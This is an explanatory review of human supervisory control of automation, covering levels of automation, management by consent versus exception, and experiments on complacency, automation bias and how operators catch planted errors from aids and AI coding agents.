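# How automation reliability and interaction style affect human supervision and override of automated suggestions

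## What does it mean to supervise automation by consent, by exception or not at all?

Supervising automation means overseeing a machine as it carries out a task and correcting its mistakes. Pilots do this with autopilots, drone crews with route planners and, more recently, programmers with AI agents that write and run code. The machine does most of the task, and the person, called the operator, decides which of its suggestions to accept and which to stop. The machine's reliability, or the share of its suggestions or actions that are correct, affects that decision. So does its interaction style, which is whether it waits for the operator's approval, goes ahead unless the operator stops it, or acts without the operator's input.

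Researchers have studied this arrangement since the 1970s under the name supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop held for the US National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In the stricter sense of the term, a computer closes the control loop itself by reading sensors, acting on the world and reading the sensors again, while the operator sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. They likened the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff between the operator and the process. The settings they considered were power plants, propulsion systems, modern aircraft and military command centres.

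*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the supervisor's job as a cycle of five parts: plan the task, teach the computer the plan, monitor what it does, intervene when the plan ends or the computer needs help, and learn from the result. (Sheridan's *Automation* counts six because it lists diagnosing problems separately.) *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* (Olson and Wuennenberg) applies the cycle to drones. An operator who receives a new routing first works out whether to change the heading or insert new waypoints, then enters the data, checks the displays for the expected turn, steps in if the aircraft does something else, and remembers the episode next time. Stopping a wrong action therefore depends heavily on the monitoring that comes before it.

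### Ten levels and four stages

The usual scale from manual work to full automation comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulators under the sea. Researchers have reprinted its list of ten levels for decades. The version below paraphrases the list and marks the interaction styles.

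| Level | What the machine does | Style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator decides and acts | Manual control |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Advice only |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Advice only |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advice only |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the operator approves | Consent |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | Exception, with a veto window |
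| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Full autonomy |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the operator asks | Full autonomy |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for a report | Full autonomy |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the operator | Full autonomy |

Mitchell and colleagues place management by consent at level 5 and management by exception at level 6. At both levels, the machine may pick the same action and show the same message, and the operator can say yes or no. If the operator does not respond, the machine takes no action at level 5, but at level 6 it acts as soon as the veto window closes. The veto window is the time between the announcement of an action and its execution. From level 7 upwards, the machine acts without first asking for consent or allowing a veto, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards. The operator can watch, take over if the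 controls allow it, or review the outcome.

The list of levels is rough. For example, some machines start an action at once, with no countdown, but let the operator stop it partway. This arrangement is common in aircraft and falls somewhere between levels 6 and 7. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, defended the levels as a language for engineers to discuss rival designs, but conceded that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria and that they deal mostly with who has the final say.

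A single number for a whole system also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone system might collect weather and traffic data and predict by itself that a storm will cross the flight path, but leave the operator to choose a new route. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of the work across all the stages the machine does.

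Supervision by consent and supervision by exception both apply between the third stage and the fourth, when a chosen action is carried out. The mistake may have occurred much earlier. If a map lacks a newly closed area, the error enters at the first stage, but the operator sees it only at the third, as a line on a screen that looks like every other line.

### From the factory office to the cockpit

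Management by exception began as advice to factory managers. According to Dekker and Woods's 1999 article on air traffic control, *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, writers such as Henry Towne were discussing the idea by 1886. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who systematized factory management, gave the best-known statement of it in *Shop Management* (1911). He described the head of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, convinced that he had to initial or stamp each one. Under Taylor's "exception principle", an assistant first goes through condensed reports and marks whatever departs from past averages or standards, whether especially good or especially bad. The manager gets a full view in a few minutes and has the rest of the day to consider "broader lines of policy" and study the character of the important men under him.

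Engineers adopted the idea in the mid-1970s, when theorists of supervisory control needed a way to describe people who oversee automatic plant. Steel mills were commissioning automatic process control in the same decade. According to Dekker and Woods, the computer took the role of Taylor's assistant, sifting the data and flagging whatever needed a human. By the 1990s, planners wanted to manage air traffic the same way. Aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from one another, and controllers, renamed traffic managers, would step in only for conflicts that the aircraft could not resolve.

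The office analogy is weaker than it seems. Taylor's manager read summaries of finished work and could spend an afternoon on them, whereas a controller has to act while the process is still running. The controller must also first judge whether the aircraft need intervention, which is hard.

Most later writers use definitions of these styles that come from aviation. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum by Billings (1991), places the ways of flying an airliner on a continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation. Near the middle is management by delegation, in which the pilot tells the autopilot to hold an altitude or follow a path and it does only that. Next is management by consent, in which the automation pursues the goals it is given on its own but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The first example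 Billings knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. He liked the principle because it kept pilots aware of what the system was about to do and let them object. He also warned that the consent had to be informed, and that researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

The same memorandum describes management by exception, in which the automation can do everything the mission requires and does it unless the pilot objects. Flight management computers already worked this way in 1991. They flew an entire programmed route, and pilots changed the program fairly often, usually during descent, when air traffic control asked for a different path.

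Autonomous operation follows the designers' instructions and needs no attention from the crew. The A320's flight computers kept the aircraft within set limits of bank and pitch. A pilot could exceed those limits only by switching off parts of the computers or by flying below their cutoff values, as one crew did in a low-altitude flyover before the accident at Mulhouse-Habsheim. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had similar protection, but its pilots could override it by pulling harder on the controls. So even an autonomous function may leave the operator some means of override, and its designers decide how much.

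The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The power to switch a device off is closer to a veto than to consent, but Billings remarked that one could argue that even a yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's nose without any command, works by consent because the pilot can disable it. That stretches the word too far, since a pilot who leaves the damper on has not approved any particular movement of the rudder.

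One machine can combine these styles. Olson and Wuennenberg describe a drone that reports its position without human involvement, while its operator handles collision avoidance manually because the intruder alarms are not reliable enough. The MD-11 rearranged its own systems after certain equipment failures, but Douglas did not fully automate any step that would irreversibly reduce the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

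### One wrong route

Suppose a drone is surveying farmland and its planning software proposes a shorter route to the next field. The route crosses an area that the authorities closed this morning. The software is using yesterday's map, but the operator received the closure notice an hour ago.

Under manual control there is no suggestion to stop. The operator draws the route, and any mistake in it is the operator's own.

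Under consent, the route appears on the screen with a request for approval. The operator has to compare it with the notice to see that it is wrong, then press "reject". If the operator is on the telephone and does nothing, the drone circles or keeps to its old course, and the new route stays on hold. The drone follows the wrong route only if the operator approves it, which can easily happen when the operator glances at the line and clicks.

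Under supervision by exception, the same route appears with a notice that the drone will take it in thirty seconds. The operator has to see the message, remember the closure, compare the two and press "stop" before the time is up. If the operator does nothing, the drone flies into the closed area. In the variant without a countdown, the drone has already turned when the operator learns of the change. Olson and Wuennenberg thought this might be more demanding for the operator than consent, because the operator has to recognise what the vehicle is doing and why, and then needs a way to interrupt it.

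Under full autonomy, the drone acts without first sending the operator a message. An operator who is watching may notice its path turning towards the closed area and take over, if the drone has controls for that. Otherwise, the violation appears in the flight log afterwards.

Waiting is the safe default in this story because a drone can circle over a field with little downside. If the suggestion were instead a sharp turn to avoid another aircraft, an absent operator under consent would hold back the one action that would prevent a collision. Under exception, the drone would turn anyway. Because consent protects against wrong actions and exception against missed ones, the better default depends on which error is more likely and which does more harm. Consent also takes time, and an operator with only a few seconds can hardly give informed consent.

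The chief reason for giving up consent is the operator's time. Earlier work on ground robots, which Mitchell and colleagues took up, estimated how many vehicles one person can handle with a simple formula:

FO = NT / IT + 1

FO, the "fan-out", is the number of vehicles one operator can handle. NT is neglect time, how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. IT is interaction time, how long the operator needs on average to put it right. If a drone can manage alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one operator can look after 9 / 3 + 1 = 4 drones. Mitchell and colleagues objected that vehicles also lose time waiting for the operator, so they added to the denominator the time a vehicle queues while the operator deals with another and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. If these waits total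 a minute and a half, the same operator can handle 9 / 4.5 + 1 = 3 drones. Every request for approval cuts into neglect time and adds to the queue. Supervision by exception should recover that time, provided that most of what the machine does needs no correction.

The same distinctions apply outside vehicles. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. If the agent uses permission prompts, it doesn't run a given command until the programmer approves it, which is a form of consent. This closely fits the cockpit definition, because the agent works towards a goal by itself but stops for agreement before certain steps. A programmer who lets the agent run without prompts, but follows its output and can interrupt it, is managing by exception. One who reads only the finished code has given the agent full autonomy.

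### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose the drone's planner proposes 100 routes in a month and 90 of them are sound, so its reliability is 90 per cent. The operator rejects 12 routes. Each rejection is an override, a term that also covers changing a suggestion or halting an action already under way. Eight of the 12 were among the ten bad routes, so the operator's catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the operator stops, is 80 per cent. The other four were sound, and rejecting them was needless override. Catch rate alone is not enough to judge supervision, because an operator who rejected every route would have a perfect catch rate but would also needlessly override 90 sound routes.

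Two further terms name ways in which supervision fails. Complacency means checking the automation less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An operator who stops opening closure notices after a good fortnight is complacent if one route in ten is still bad. Automation bias is the use of a machine's answer in place of one's own search for and weighing of information; Mitchell and colleagues describe it as failing to look for evidence against the computer's solution, or disregarding such evidence. An operator with the closure notice open on the next screen, who approves the route because the planner has marked it "clear", shows automation bias. The two often occur together, but a person can check every single route and still give the planner's label too much weight. (Alarms add another pair of terms, compliance for acting when the alarm sounds and reliance for not checking while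 it is silent.)

The share of suggestions that are wrong and get through is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the operator misses. For the planner above, that is 0.10 × 0.20, or two bad routes in every 100. If an update raises the planner's reliability from 90 to 95 per cent and the operator still catches 80 per cent of the errors, one bad route in 100 gets through. If the operator relaxes and catches only 50 per cent, 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5 in 100, get through, which is worse than with the old planner. The update reduces the number of bad routes that get through only if the operator catches more than 60 per cent of the errors.

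## How can an experiment show whether an operator is supervising well?

To measure what share of wrong suggestions an operator catches, experimenters need to know which suggestions were wrong. In real workplaces, people often find this out late or never. Experimenters therefore build a simulated task, plant errors in the suggestions, and record how the operator responds to each error.

### A life-support system with one wrong diagnosis

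In a typical experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then went off, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. One group did this by hand. The other three had an automated aid that named the cause. For one group the aid did nothing more, for another it also listed the steps to take, and for the last it carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis, which is called management by consent.

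The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and the 19th incorrectly, so its reliability was about 95 per cent. The students knew it was imperfect, and the experimenters had told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

A supervisor with nothing else to do can check everything, so experimenters usually add a competing task. Here the students also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The plant's readings were hidden, and a student had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged each click, so the record showed what each student looked at as well as what they decided.

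Between 36 and 50 per cent of the students in the three aided groups accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 found the true cause of the same fault. Without the unaided group, nobody could tell whether the aid had misled people or the fault was hard to diagnose.

The choice of interaction style affects what such a log can show. Operators click to accept each suggestion under consent, but accept by doing nothing under exception. The log then looks the same whether an operator checked the suggestion and agreed or was away from the desk, so the experimenter needs separate evidence of checking. Timing can also distort a comparison. In an earlier study of nearly the same task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that operators whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking than operators with a less automated aid. But Manzey and colleagues point out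 that the veto window was fixed. Those operators could not speed anything up by agreeing quickly, and may have checked more because they had to wait anyway.

### Choices that change the result

To test the effect of reliability, an experimenter can give each group a machine with a different level of reliability. Schuler (2024) did this in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* with five groups of 25 people, who searched images for threats while performing a tracking task. Participants in this design can't carry habits from one machine to another, but people vary a good deal, so small groups can differ by chance.

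The alternative is to put the same people through every condition, so that each person serves as their own comparison. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. The order of conditions varied so that practice and tiredness would not favour any of them, but this does not stop one task from influencing the next. Participants found 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

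Experimenters must also decide whether to tell operators how reliable the automation is. Schuler gave some operators figures for this and left others to learn it from feedback. Those with the figures adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. Withholding the figures is closer to most jobs, but the experiment then partly measures how fast operators learn. If the reliability changes partway through, the experiment can test whether operators notice, as long as the experimenters don't average the results over the whole session.

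People's response to an aid's first failure can differ from their response to later ones. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues showed half of them a wrong diagnosis early on. When the aid failed at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students accepted its answer, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. An average over many planted errors therefore mostly describes people who already know that the machine makes mistakes. The first failure is probably a better model of a rare accident, but each participant can experience only one.

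Students are easier to recruit than pilots, and a student sample can show that complacency exists, since Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found it in novices and experts alike. But a student sample is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied, beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven members.

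### Telling wrong from right, and being suspicious

Operator A is the drone operator who reviewed 100 routes, ten of them bad. Two hypothetical operators, B and C, review the same routes.

| Operator | Bad routes stopped (of 10) | Sound routes stopped (of 90) | Overrides | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 12 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 18 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

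An override rate measures how often an operator objects, but it does not measure whether the objections are right. Operators A and B both override 12 per cent of the routes, yet A stops eight bad ones and B stops one.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to detecting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that every suggestion looks wrong to the operator to some degree. Wrong suggestions look worse on average, but the impressions overlap because some good routes look odd and some bad ones look fine. The operator overrides any suggestion that looks worse than a certain threshold. Sensitivity (d′, or "d prime") is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right suggestions, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold,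 or how much evidence the operator needs before overriding.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate and F is the share of correct suggestions that the operator overrides. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For operator A, H is 0.80 and F is 4/90, or 0.044. Their z values are 0.84 and −1.70, so d′ is 2.54 and c is 0.43. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell wrong suggestions from correct ones. A positive c means that the operator leans towards accepting suggestions.

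C catches more bad routes than A but is hardly better at recognising them. C is more suspicious, so one extra catch comes with five extra needless overrides. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish better recognition from greater suspicion, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out in a study where language models did the overseeing. B needs a clearer display or better training, whereas for A and C the only issue is where to set the threshold for overriding. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. A machine's recommendation can also move the threshold, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal overall performance can hide such a shift.

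The sign of c is easy to misread when comparing studies. A negative c means a readiness to reject in *Beyond Accuracy* but a readiness to accept in *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

Even a rise in sensitivity (d′) does not prove that people use an aid well. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compared people's sensitivity with an optimum for aids that were 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable. People discriminated better with the two more reliable aids, but came closer to the optimum as reliability fell. A less reliable aid can improve sensitivity less, so people who use it badly fall less far short of the optimum.

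### When does a miss count as complacency?

A low d′ may mean either that the operator looked but didn't see the problem or that they never looked. Many researchers have not made this distinction. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, they often counted a missed error, or a slow response to one, as complacency.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). In their view, a miss doesn't show complacency unless the operator checked less often than an optimal observer would have.

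Nobody can watch several displays at once, so even an operator who supervises well can miss errors. Suppose that a sign of trouble stays on one display for ten seconds, and that the other displays need so much attention that the best schedule is to check this one every 40 seconds. An operator who follows the schedule perfectly will see the sign one time in four, and will miss it the other three times because of how the job is designed. An operator who checks every two minutes is complacent, even if they happen to look at the right moment and catch the error.

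This standard requires measuring how often the operator looks. Eye tracking can record how often and for how long the operator looks at the part of the screen that shows the automation's work. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* recommends eye tracking for tasks where the automation has its own area of the screen. Click logs identify more precisely which reading a person opened, but the extra click may discourage checking.

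The standard also requires defining the optimal amount of checking. Manzey and colleagues listed the checks that a student needed to confirm each diagnosis: two readings for the simplest faults, three or four for harder ones, and two readings plus two test interventions in the system for the hardest. While the aid was working properly, students carried out 93.5 per cent of these checks. Of the 18 who later accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened all the information they needed, so they were not complacent by a count of checks.

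A person can open every necessary reading and still supervise poorly. Clicks and glances show where attention went, but not whether the person took anything in. Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had spent no more time than on a normal fault. In the second experiment, the experimenters stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the students had seen. Five had opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, and four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower.

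Gaze data from the coding study were even harder to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues found fewer and smaller eye movements in tasks where participants resolved the hidden defect, but when they compared each participant's successes with that person's own failures, most of these differences disappeared and one reversed. Time was a better sign. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair. Participants' own assessments were of little use, since they rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), where a new interface made people more confident and helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

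People can disagree about how much checking is best. Under a list of necessary readings, an operator must make a full check every time, however long it takes. Suppose that checking a route takes one minute, always reveals any error and saves an hour of rework if the route is bad. Checking then saves time overall only if more than one route in 60 is bad, so an operator who skips checks when the planner errs less often than that is being sensible.

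Bagheri and Jamieson made a fuller attempt in 2004. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring grew more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The model's optimal strategy was also the same at every level of reliability, unlike in the simple sum above. Whether monitoring counts as complacent therefore depends heavily on the penalties the modeller chooses.

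### Five errors in a hundred

Reliable automation makes few errors, so it is hard to measure how often an operator catches them. Suppose an operator reviews 100 suggestions from a machine that is 95 per cent reliable, and stops three of the five wrong ones. The catch rate is 60 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, so the operator could be missing most errors or almost none. The needless override rate can be estimated more precisely because 95 of the suggestions are correct. If the operator overrode four of those, the interval would run from about 1 to 10 per cent.

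A perfect score on only five errors does not show that an operator catches nearly all errors. An operator with a true catch rate of 55 per cent has a one-in-20 chance of catching all five. The Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of how well people use AI, met the same limit when it tried out test items on an AI alone. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), five runs of an item could show at most that the AI's success rate was below 45 per cent. Perfect scores also break the formula for d′, since z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half an override to the count and one suggestion to the total, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent. With so few errors, the result depends heavily on the correction.

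Estimating a catch rate of 60 per cent to within ten points either way takes about 92 errors. An operator would have to see about 1,840 suggestions to meet that many errors at 95 per cent reliability, and about 9,200 at 99 per cent. Experimenters can plant errors more densely, but they are no longer studying a highly reliable machine. They can also pool many people who each meet one error, as Manzey and colleagues did. Pooling gives an average but doesn't show how well any one operator supervises, and the groups still have to be large. Manzey and colleagues had 14 people in each aided group. The confidence interval for the lowest acceptance rate, 5 of 14, runs from 13 to 65 per cent, and the interval for the highest, 7 of 14, runs from 23 to 77 per cent. They found no significant difference between the aids, but with groups that small they could easily have missed a large one.

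### From the laboratory to the job

Errors are usually more common in the laboratory than at work. In typical vigilance experiments, the critical events that people watch for make up 2 to 5 per cent of all events, and Grier and colleagues (2003) noted that the share at work may be lower. In the coding study, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four tasks out of six. People who meet that many errors have good reason to look for them. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second.

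Low stakes, by contrast, probably reduce the catch rate in a laboratory. Some of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said they checked important work more closely than unimportant work, and a laboratory participant loses nothing by accepting bad code. A laboratory catch rate may therefore be higher or lower than the rate on the job, and there is no standard way to correct for the difference.

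Experiments also give operators only a few hours to form habits that develop over months or years at work. Manzey and colleagues suspected that their study understated the loss of manual skill for this reason. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and have lost touch with what overseers do in practice.

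Differences between groups in an experiment carry over to real work better than absolute detection rates do. If people who must approve each action catch more planted errors than people who can only veto, on the same task and with the same error rate, the difference may well hold outside the experiment, because the low stakes affected both groups. The inference fails if the better style depends on how rare errors are. Operators might check requests carefully while errors are frequent, then approve by reflex after several hundred correct requests. To test this, an experimenter has to show operators that many correct requests before planting an error, or plant one in their daily work.

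## Do operators monitor less when automation is more reliable?

Operators usually check automation less when it is more reliable, but mainly when they have other work to do. A careful person would also skip some of those checks, so a low rate of catching automation errors doesn't necessarily mean that operators were careless.

Complacency was a label in accident reports before anyone measured it. NASA's database of aviation incidents had a code for it, which referred to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Most later work on the subject builds on the paper's two experiments.

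### Four gauges and two other jobs

Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment. Its 24 participants did two jobs by hand. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level.

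The third job was to watch four gauges for temperature and pressure, and the computer did most of it. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted away from the middle of its scale. If the computer detected the drift, a red light came on and the computer reset the gauge within four seconds, while the participant's keys were locked. If the computer missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the drift and press the right key. Participants were therefore supervising a machine that acted without their approval, and its only errors were missed drifts.

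Reliability in this experiment was the share of drifts that the computer caught. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 drifts (87.5 per cent) for some participants and nine (56 per cent) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also told them that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch any drifts it missed.

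The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the next 11 blocks, the group whose automation alternated in reliability caught significantly more of its failures. That group's catch rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning. The constant-reliability group improved but never matched the other group, although both had detected drifts equally well by hand at the start.

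The experimenters had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment." According to this idea, people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and routine and repetition harden that view. The view doesn't settle if the device's behavior keeps changing.

The level of reliability made no significant difference in this experiment, although people often cite it as proof that high reliability makes people complacent. Participants whose computer missed seven drifts in every block monitored about as badly as those whose computer missed two, which surprised the experimenters. This is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter, though, because the 24 participants were split among four arrangements, with about six in each, and a participant with the more reliable computer had only 20 failures to catch in the ten blocks before the shutdown.

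The comparison between constant and alternating machines is much stronger. Both groups of machines were right 72 per cent of the time on average, so a difference in the number of errors cannot explain the result. The people with alternating machines monitored better and still tracked the target and managed the fuel as well as the others did. By these measures, the people who missed most of the failures could have caught more of them without doing worse at their other tasks.

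Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught automation failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

### Does the level matter as well?

Later experiments suggest that operators monitor less when automation is more reliable. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey describe a 1993 follow-up by May, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people caught fewer failures as reliability rose. Even when the automation was unreliable, they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

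The automation in these experiments was far less reliable than anything certified to fly. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) reports two studies with realistic reliability levels, in which participants monitored an aviation display while flying by hand. Monitoring declined severely. The second study included a test of whether participants noticed a single failure over three sessions. With highly reliable systems, detection kept worsening as participants gained experience. Performance was worse still when displays took more mental effort to read. Participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well, which suggests that reliability might reduce checking by increasing trust.

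In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people each supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. Across the three feeds, the automation made only two errors, a missed target and a false alarm. About a third of participants noticed the missed target, and about two thirds noticed the false alarm. Each person encountered each kind of error only once, so the results reveal little about any individual operator. Still, the experiment comes closer than most to the conditions of a job where automation rarely fails.

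By contrast, one experiment found that people monitored more reliable automation about as closely as less reliable automation. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Participants caught failures at about the same rate on all of them, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally. A heavier workload lowered the catch rate.

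A difference in study design could explain the disagreement. Bailey's participants who used a highly reliable system had time to get used to it. Foroughi and colleagues' participants had to work out which of several similar displays was the reliable one, and they seem to have formed a single opinion of the whole set. Operators can adjust their checking to a system's reliability only if they notice how reliable it is. Someone supervising ten drones of varying reliability may therefore watch the least reliable drone no more closely than the others.

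People do notice changes in reliability over time. Schuler summarises a maritime simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in which an aid helped participants identify vessels. When the aid was right 75 per cent of the time throughout, participants accepted its answers increasingly often. When its reliability varied between 55 and 95 per cent, acceptance rose and fell with it, falling more after a drop in reliability than it rose after an improvement. The experiment had no second task, so people can come to rely more on an aid as they get used to it even without competing work. However, accepting more answers does not necessarily mean monitoring less, because people may have checked the answers and agreed with them.

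Something similar may happen with AI agents. In the 2026 coding experiment described in the last section, programmers found hidden defects more often right after a visible failure. The agent's overall accuracy was the same for everyone, so this is an effect of a recent error, not of overall reliability.

### What competes for the operator's attention

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these results to how people divide attention. A manual task needs constant input, and neglecting it has an immediate effect. If the participant lets go of the joystick, for example, the target slides away. An automated task mostly runs without input, so a busy operator shifts attention from it to the manual tasks, usually without bad consequences.

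In their account, this absence of consequences helps make skipping checks a habit. Each time an operator skips a check and the machine is right, the operator saves some effort. After many repetitions, the operator skips checks routinely until something interrupts the habit, usually a visible failure. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", a term from research on why people stop taking precautions that have never seemed to matter.

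This explanation accounts for much of the evidence. When watching the gauges is the only task, people do it well because nothing else competes for their attention. When automation alternates between high and low reliability, a period of low reliability every 20 minutes keeps interrupting the habit. The explanation also fits the life-support experiments, where students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept its later mistake.

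This explanation fits less well for the people whose computer missed seven drifts in every ten minutes, since so many failures should have interrupted any habit. They may not have noticed many of the failures, because the gauge returned to normal by itself if nobody pressed a key within ten seconds. A participant who was looking at the fuel tanks saw neither the drift nor any sign of having missed it, and could have gone on believing that the computer was doing well. Many real errors also go unnoticed, at least for a time. For example, a programmer who approves code with a hidden defect gets the same feedback that day as if the code were good.

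Eye movements provide more direct evidence. The review describes a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which air traffic controllers worked with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid failed to report had looked at the radar less often than when they worked without the aid.

Operators can also look at the right information without paying attention to it. The account covers this case too, and Parasuraman and Manzey use it to link complacency with automation bias. In their view, both come from giving too little attention to evidence that would contradict the machine, whether the operator never opens the reading or opens it and doesn't take it in. Some of the life-support students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened the readings without taking them in.

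It is unclear from this account whether operators are wrong to divide their attention this way. A sensible manager would also move effort from a task that rarely needs it to one that always does. Bagheri and Jamieson's model suggested that people monitor a highly reliable machine more efficiently with practice, whereas Bailey's participants kept getting worse. Both could be true, because a person can time their checks of a display better and still catch fewer of its failures.

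### The 70 per cent line

If people check reliable automation too little and unreliable automation slows them down and causes mistakes, there may be a level of reliability below which they are better off without it. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for this level in a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, such as alarms. As Schuler recounts, they took 35 results from these studies, compared each with how well people did the same task by hand, and fitted a line to the differences. The line showed people doing better with the aid than without it when its reliability was above about 70 per cent, and worse when it was below. People with poor aids tended to maintain their performance on their other task and do worse on the aided one.

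The figure is an average over very different tasks, though engineers often quote it as a design rule. Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation in the results, and some of the rest must come from how good people are without help. A person who gets 60 per cent of cases right alone can gain from following an aid that gets 65 per cent right, while one who gets 95 per cent right alone loses by following an aid that gets 80 per cent right. A bad aid does harm because people follow it when they shouldn't, or spend time on it that they needed for something else. In theory, an aid that takes no time to consult should never make anyone worse off, because they could ignore it.

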